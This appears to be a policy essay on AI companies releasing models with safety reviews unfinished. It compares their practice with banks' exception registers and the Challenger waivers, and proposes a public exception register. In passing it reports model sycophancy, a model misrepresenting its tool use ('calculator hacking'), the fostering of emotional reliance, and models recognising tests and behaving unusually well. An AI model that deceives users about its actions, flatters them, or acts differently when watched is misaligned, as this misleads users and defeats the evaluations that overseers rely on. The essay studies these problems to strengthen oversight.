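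A late review of a hosted model can thus keep two-thirds of its value, but the value falls quickly with further delay. If harm built up evenly over a year, 75 units of it would remain after three months and 20 after almost ten months. Companies now replace models much faster than that. If a model were in use for 60 days and its review finished 45 days late, 25 units of harm would remain and the review would avoid 0.7 units.

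Harm may not build up evenly. One attack in the first week could cause most of it, or attackers might need months to learn how to use the model. The share of later harm that withdrawal would stop is also uncertain. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, as Anthropic argued about Fable, that share might be only 10 per cent, and the value would fall from 2.0 to 0.2.

Reviewers may be more likely to find the flaw after release, because they can study how people use the model. If the chance rose from 60 to 90 per cent, the late review would avoid about 3.0 units, the same as the earlier one. Something similar happened with GPT-4o, where users noticed within days what the tests had missed.

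That is a reason to add a second review rather than postpone the first. In the example, a review before release leaves a 2 per cent chance of an undetected flaw. If a second review finds half of those flaws with 75 units still to come, it avoids 0.7 units on top of the 3.0 already avoided.

### Better filters, warnings and lessons

A late review can be useful even if the company keeps the model in service. OpenAI reduced much of GPT-4o's flattery with a new system prompt before it restored the older version, and Anthropic's new classifier was a similar repair. Such repairs are faster than training a new model and less disruptive than a shutdown, but they only work while the developer controls the served version.

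A warning can help users of an open-weight model even when a recall cannot. If researchers found that the model gave dangerous advice about drug doses, a hospital using it could have a pharmacist check its advice or choose another model. The warning would also help attackers find the flaw, so researchers may need to withhold some details. Anthropic has set up a programme for outside researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable, and is creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

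The lessons for later models may last longest. OpenAI's new tests for sycophancy apply to models it had not yet built in April 2025, and complaints about the loss of GPT-4o influenced the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The calculation above leaves out these effects because it includes only the harm that withdrawal prevents. Such lessons give a company a reason to finish an overdue review even after it has replaced the model.

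### Simulating a release in advance

OpenAI has tried to get some of the evidence that normally comes from users before it releases a model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study published in July, tested a method with four steps:

1. Take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
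2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use another AI model to check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search for new kinds.
4. Treat the share of bad replies as a forecast, then compare it with real conversations after release.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to deceiving users about tool use. They left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the results offer little evidence about those uses.

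The main comparison was with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), compared with 7 of 13 (54 per cent) for the difficult prompts. This is a large advantage from a small sample.

The simulation did less well against a simple baseline, the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It came closer in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall. Many rates had barely changed, which favored the baseline. Of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half, the simulation came closer in 8.

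The team also revised its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 20 April, weeks after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The original forecasts, the only ones OpenAI had at launch, did better on average than the difficult prompts, but the difference was not statistically clear. The published figures therefore reflect an improved method rather than what OpenAI knew on release day.

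The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this to technical differences between the simulation and the real service. Without them, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The method was better at discovering the behaviour than at predicting its rate. When the team tested it retrospectively on GPT-5.1, where calculator hacking first appeared, they found that it would have revealed the problem before release.

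Another error is closer to the problem with GPT-4o. The team forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 32.1. GPT-5.2's rate of 12.6 would have been a slightly more accurate forecast. The simulation examines only one reply at a time, whereas reliance can develop over many conversations, but early experiments with longer exchanges did not noticeably improve the forecasts, so this limitation may not explain the error.

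The method has a clear advantage with models that recognise tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it identified at least 98.9 per cent of ordinary tests and mistook 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at close to the same rate as real ones. A model is therefore less likely to recognise a simulation as a test and behave unusually well as a result.

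Outsiders could use a weaker form of the method without OpenAI's private data, provided they had access to the model before release. Using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the researchers were right about 64 per cent of the time when predicting which of two models would misbehave less. OpenAI already uses its own version in its releases and included estimates from realistic conversations in the system card for GPT-5.5.

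For rare but severe harms, OpenAI still considers traditional tests better. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 50 times a week.

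## What the releases have in common when entered in a bank-style register

AI companies do not publish exception registers like the ones banks keep, but their system cards, statements and replies to critics contain many of the details such a register would record. The table covers six releases from 2025 and 2026. Claude Opus 4 is included for comparison, because Anthropic's rules allowed its release.

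| Release | Missing step | Public reason | Approver named | Controls in place | Due date | Completed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Report on dangerous-capability tests, and possibly some of the tests | Still a preview | An internal council, without names | Some limits on use | None ("coming soon") | Report published after 34 to 45 days; test dates not public |
| Deep Think, February 2026 | Published tests of the upgraded system | Tests of Gemini 3 Pro applied | Not public | Open only to Ultra subscribers and selected outside users | None | Results published after 7 days; test dates not public |
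| GPT-5.4 Pro | Published safety tests of the Pro version | None reported | Chief executive or delegate, under the framework | OpenAI's existing filters | None | No results reported; some published for GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Claude Opus 4 | Finding on whether it had crossed the biological threshold | Tests were inconclusive | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy | Full ASL-3 safeguards | None | Still open in February 2026 |
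| GPT-5.3-Codex | Strong safeguards against misalignment in internal use | Rule covers only models with long-range autonomy | Chief executive or delegate, under the framework | Monitoring after the event | None | Stronger monitoring began with newer models, after the July incident |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Score within the limit on lying | Limit does not cover coding models | Not public | None reported against lying | None | No |

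"Not public" does not mean that nobody approved the release, only that the company has not said who did.

No company set a date for finishing the missing work, so none of these releases could ever become overdue.

The reasons also differ from those in a bank's register. A bank has to explain why it needs a model before the check is finished, and often the real reason is that the business is in a hurry. None of the AI companies gave that reason. In four of the six rows, the company argued that nothing was missing because the report was not due yet, older tests covered the system, or the rule did not apply to this kind of model. Some of these arguments are better than others, but under each one the company had nothing to approve or finish. Only Anthropic said openly at release that a question about its model remained unanswered, and it also had the strongest controls.

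Whether a company finished the work depended largely on the kind of work. Google's late reports took weeks, whereas Anthropic's question about Claude Opus 4 was still open after nine months. Writing up results mostly takes staff time, so a company can reasonably promise a date. It cannot promise to settle a difficult scientific question by a certain day, but it can have permission to use the model expire on a set date unless someone renews it.

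Two of the rows also depend on tests of another system. The Federal Reserve and the other American agencies advise banks to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, because several models may rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. If a biology test gave falsely low scores for one AI model, every later release that relied on that result would share the error. A register with a column for tests of other systems would let staff find all those releases at once.

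### How the entries compare with a bank's

Under the 2011 banking guidance, risk-control staff grant temporary exceptions. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes that decision, alone or with one other officer. A chief executive has more power than a risk manager to stop a launch, but also more to gain from going ahead.

The 2026 guidance names no approver, but it calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective experts with enough standing in the bank to get things changed. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the expertise but is less independent, because OpenAI's leaders appoint its members and chair, decide each year whether to reappoint the members, and can act without the group. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the leaders' power to override the group. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release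 independently of the executives.

None of the six entries has an expiry date. They therefore fall short of the 2011 guidance, which called for timelines, but not of its 2026 replacement, which does not mention them. The closest equivalent was in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which required the company to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, but did not require it to answer the question that had led it to apply them.

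The controls vary most. Anthropic's filters addressed the missing finding directly, because they would block help with biological weapons whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex addressed the right risk but could not stop a harmful action in progress. The restrictions on Deep Think reduced the number of users, but most of those users were premium subscribers, and a subscription is not evidence of good intentions.

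Some AI releases did better than the minimum for banks. American supervisors ask a bank only for "appropriate controls" while validation is incomplete, but Anthropic applied the full set of safeguards for the higher level. A bank can also keep its whole register private, whereas OpenAI published its interpretation of the misalignment rule with GPT-5.3-Codex, and xAI disclosed the score that broke the company's own limit.

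OpenAI's later handling of Astra is better still. The company disclosed its doubts about the model's cyber capabilities on 7 August 2026, before release. On 1 September, after more tests, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. Readers can therefore tell when OpenAI had doubts and when it resolved them, which they can't do for any of the six releases in the table.

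### Exception procedures in safety frameworks

The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each contain parts of an exception procedure, but none contains a complete one with a named approver, compensating controls, an expiry date and a record that outsiders can see.

| Framework | Departure it allows | Approver | Main condition | End date | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
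| Anthropic, May 2025 | Interim measures while required safeguards are not ready | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Same level of assurance | None | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Departures from the protections in a Risk Report | No specific approver | Strong effort to keep lasting changes from significantly raising risk | None | The public, generally in a later Risk Report |
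| OpenAI, April 2025 | Weaker safeguards after a competitor releases a comparable model without them | Chief executive or delegate | No meaningful increase in overall risk | None | The public |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | No capability assessment for some low-risk external uses | "Appropriate governance function" | Remaining risk acceptable even if the model has crossed a threshold | None | Not specified |

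Anthropic's 2025 clause came closest. If interim measures fell short, the company would withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the problem was their security. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until its security met the standard. These consequences gave staff a reason to finish the work even without a deadline.

Anthropic dropped this clause when it rewrote the policy in 2026, and now relies mainly on its Risk Reports to disclose departures. The policy allows the information in a report to be up to 30 days old at publication. Reports can be up to six months apart, so the public might not learn of a departure that began just after the cut-off for about seven months. The duty to avoid a significant increase in risk is also weaker for temporary changes, although an attacker may need only a few days without a filter.

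Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff were also to follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive where the policy's wording was unclear, and the company would aim to clarify the text in its next update. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.3-Codex. Such a rule settles who decides but does not oblige the company to publish the decision on release day.

Google DeepMind has more room to depart from its own recommendations. It recommends a level of security for the weights of any model that reaches a critical level, but can accept less if it "otherwise" judges the security adequate. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company may also change the threshold if it considers the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This makes sense if the original threshold was too low, but a later model with the same abilities might then not trigger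 an alert, and someone who read only the newer report could take that as a sign of lower risk.

OpenAI already has a procedure for conditional approval. If its advisory group finds the safeguards for a planned release inadequate, the group can recommend different conditions for going ahead. The company promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, but it asks for a more complete record when engineers alter its critical computer systems. More than one person should approve such a change, and staff should record it and be able to reverse it. A similar rule for releases with a missing safety step would supply much of what a register needs.

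METR lists nine other published frameworks, and many of them probably lack the basic elements of an exception procedure. Across all twelve, Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Without such an officer or an auditor, a company may have nobody independent to grant an exception or to check later that staff met its conditions. The scores cover written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice.

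### Where the comparison with banks fails

An AI company can limit a release at first, much as a bank caps its lending under a new model, and in 2026 several companies gave vetted users access first. But most of the models in the table were released to a large public immediately, and even a company that limits access cannot measure the worst harms the way a bank counts defaults.

Suppose a model doubles the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The chance of a year without a catastrophe falls only from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent, so a quiet year is almost no evidence about whether the model is dangerous. Several months without defaults, by contrast, would give a lender real evidence that its forecast was sound.

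Stelling and colleagues add that aviation and other dangerous industries became safer by learning from accidents. If a harm is irreversible or worldwide, there may be no chance to learn from it. A bank can treat the weeks after an early release as part of the test, as long as it has limited its losses. For the most severe AI risks, a company has to rely on indirect signs such as attempted misuse, successful jailbreaks and new test results. An entry for an AI release should therefore list which of these signs would end the permission, because the harm itself may come too late to serve as a trigger.

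These harms also fall mainly on people outside the company. If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients had no part in the decision to release it. That is a reason for AI companies to show outsiders more of their registers than banks show their customers.

However, the table is unfair to AI companies in one respect, because a company that has published nothing may still have a full internal record. Google DeepMind, for example, consults a "record of adherence" when it reviews its framework each year. Banks keep their registers confidential too, and the public learned about the conditions on JPMorgan's risk model only because its trading loss led to investigations. But a bank's supervisor can demand its register, whereas few people outside an AI company have had any comparable power.

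### Proposals for recording exceptions

Some outsiders gained more access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

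Like the auditors that Illinois will require, an assessor with enough access could check whether the tests came before the release decision. But these assessments depend on the companies' consent. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, so one studying hacking might never see a decision to skip a biology test.

Governments could give evaluators powers more like a bank examiner's. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for common rules on transparency and accountability, and for stronger public institutions to test models before release and support independent assessments. A discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

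Other proposals would create parts of a register. Abraham and Bucknall want a public log of changes to the served version of a model, and Stelling and colleagues want companies to log and justify changes to their frameworks. These logs would show when a company had changed its model or framework, but not when it had skipped a required step without changing either.

A register of release exceptions could fill that gap without helping attackers. On release day, a company could publish the missing step, the reason, the approver's position and the date the permission lapses. It could give assessors a confidential version with sensitive details, such as which requests get past a filter. The company would add one line to the register if the exception ended on time, and otherwise would have to publish a renewal or withdraw the model.

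The register should also cover internal use. During the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI ran models with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. That may have been a reasonable way to test them, but a register limited to public releases would not have recorded the reduced safeguards. A bank's inventory covers the models its own staff use, which for most banks are the important ones.

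Legal risk could discourage honest entries. Because California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, an entry recording that staff had skipped a required step could become evidence of a violation. A company could reduce this risk by writing an exception procedure into its framework, since using the procedure properly would then count as following the framework. The procedure would need strict conditions, or the company could use it to excuse almost any release.

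### Whether a register would make exceptions routine

A further objection is that a form for exceptions makes them easier to grant. Staff who once had to argue that a release was safe enough without a required test might only have to fill in a reason and a date. After a few uneventful releases, managers might treat the form as the normal way to launch a model.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The accident began when hot gas escaped past rubber seals in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights, although the original design did not allow for any. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return seemed to confirm their decision. Vaughan called this the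 *normalization of deviance*, meaning that people gradually accept as normal what they would once have treated as a warning.

Her account is especially awkward for supporters of a register because she found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules. The agency had formal reviews and written waivers. In 1985 it placed a launch constraint on the shuttle because of the seals, so someone had to resolve the problem or waive the constraint before each flight. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that a manager had waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. The senior officials who approved that flight did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

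NASA's experience is good evidence that paperwork alone does not prevent dangerous exceptions. It is weaker evidence against keeping records, since the investigators could count the waivers only because NASA had recorded them. If the senior officials had seen the count before the launch, they would have had reason to ask why nobody had fixed the seals.

Departures can also become routine without anyone filling in a form, as happened with OpenAI's Pro versions before GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI may have had a sound reason each time, but outsiders had no list where they could see the pattern.

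A count of exceptions is most useful when each decision looks reasonable by itself. A company that releases four models every quarter might make an exception for one in the first quarter, two in the second and all four in the third. Each of the seven exceptions might have a convincing reason, but the count would show that by the third quarter the company was no longer following its normal procedure for any release.

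A company could also decide in advance what happens after a set number of exceptions. For example, the third exception for the same missing step could go to the board, which would have to delay the release or change the rule publicly. Similarly, a British bank should question a model's design after repeated adjustments. NASA's launch constraint had no such limit, so the manager could grant the sixth waiver in the same way as the first.
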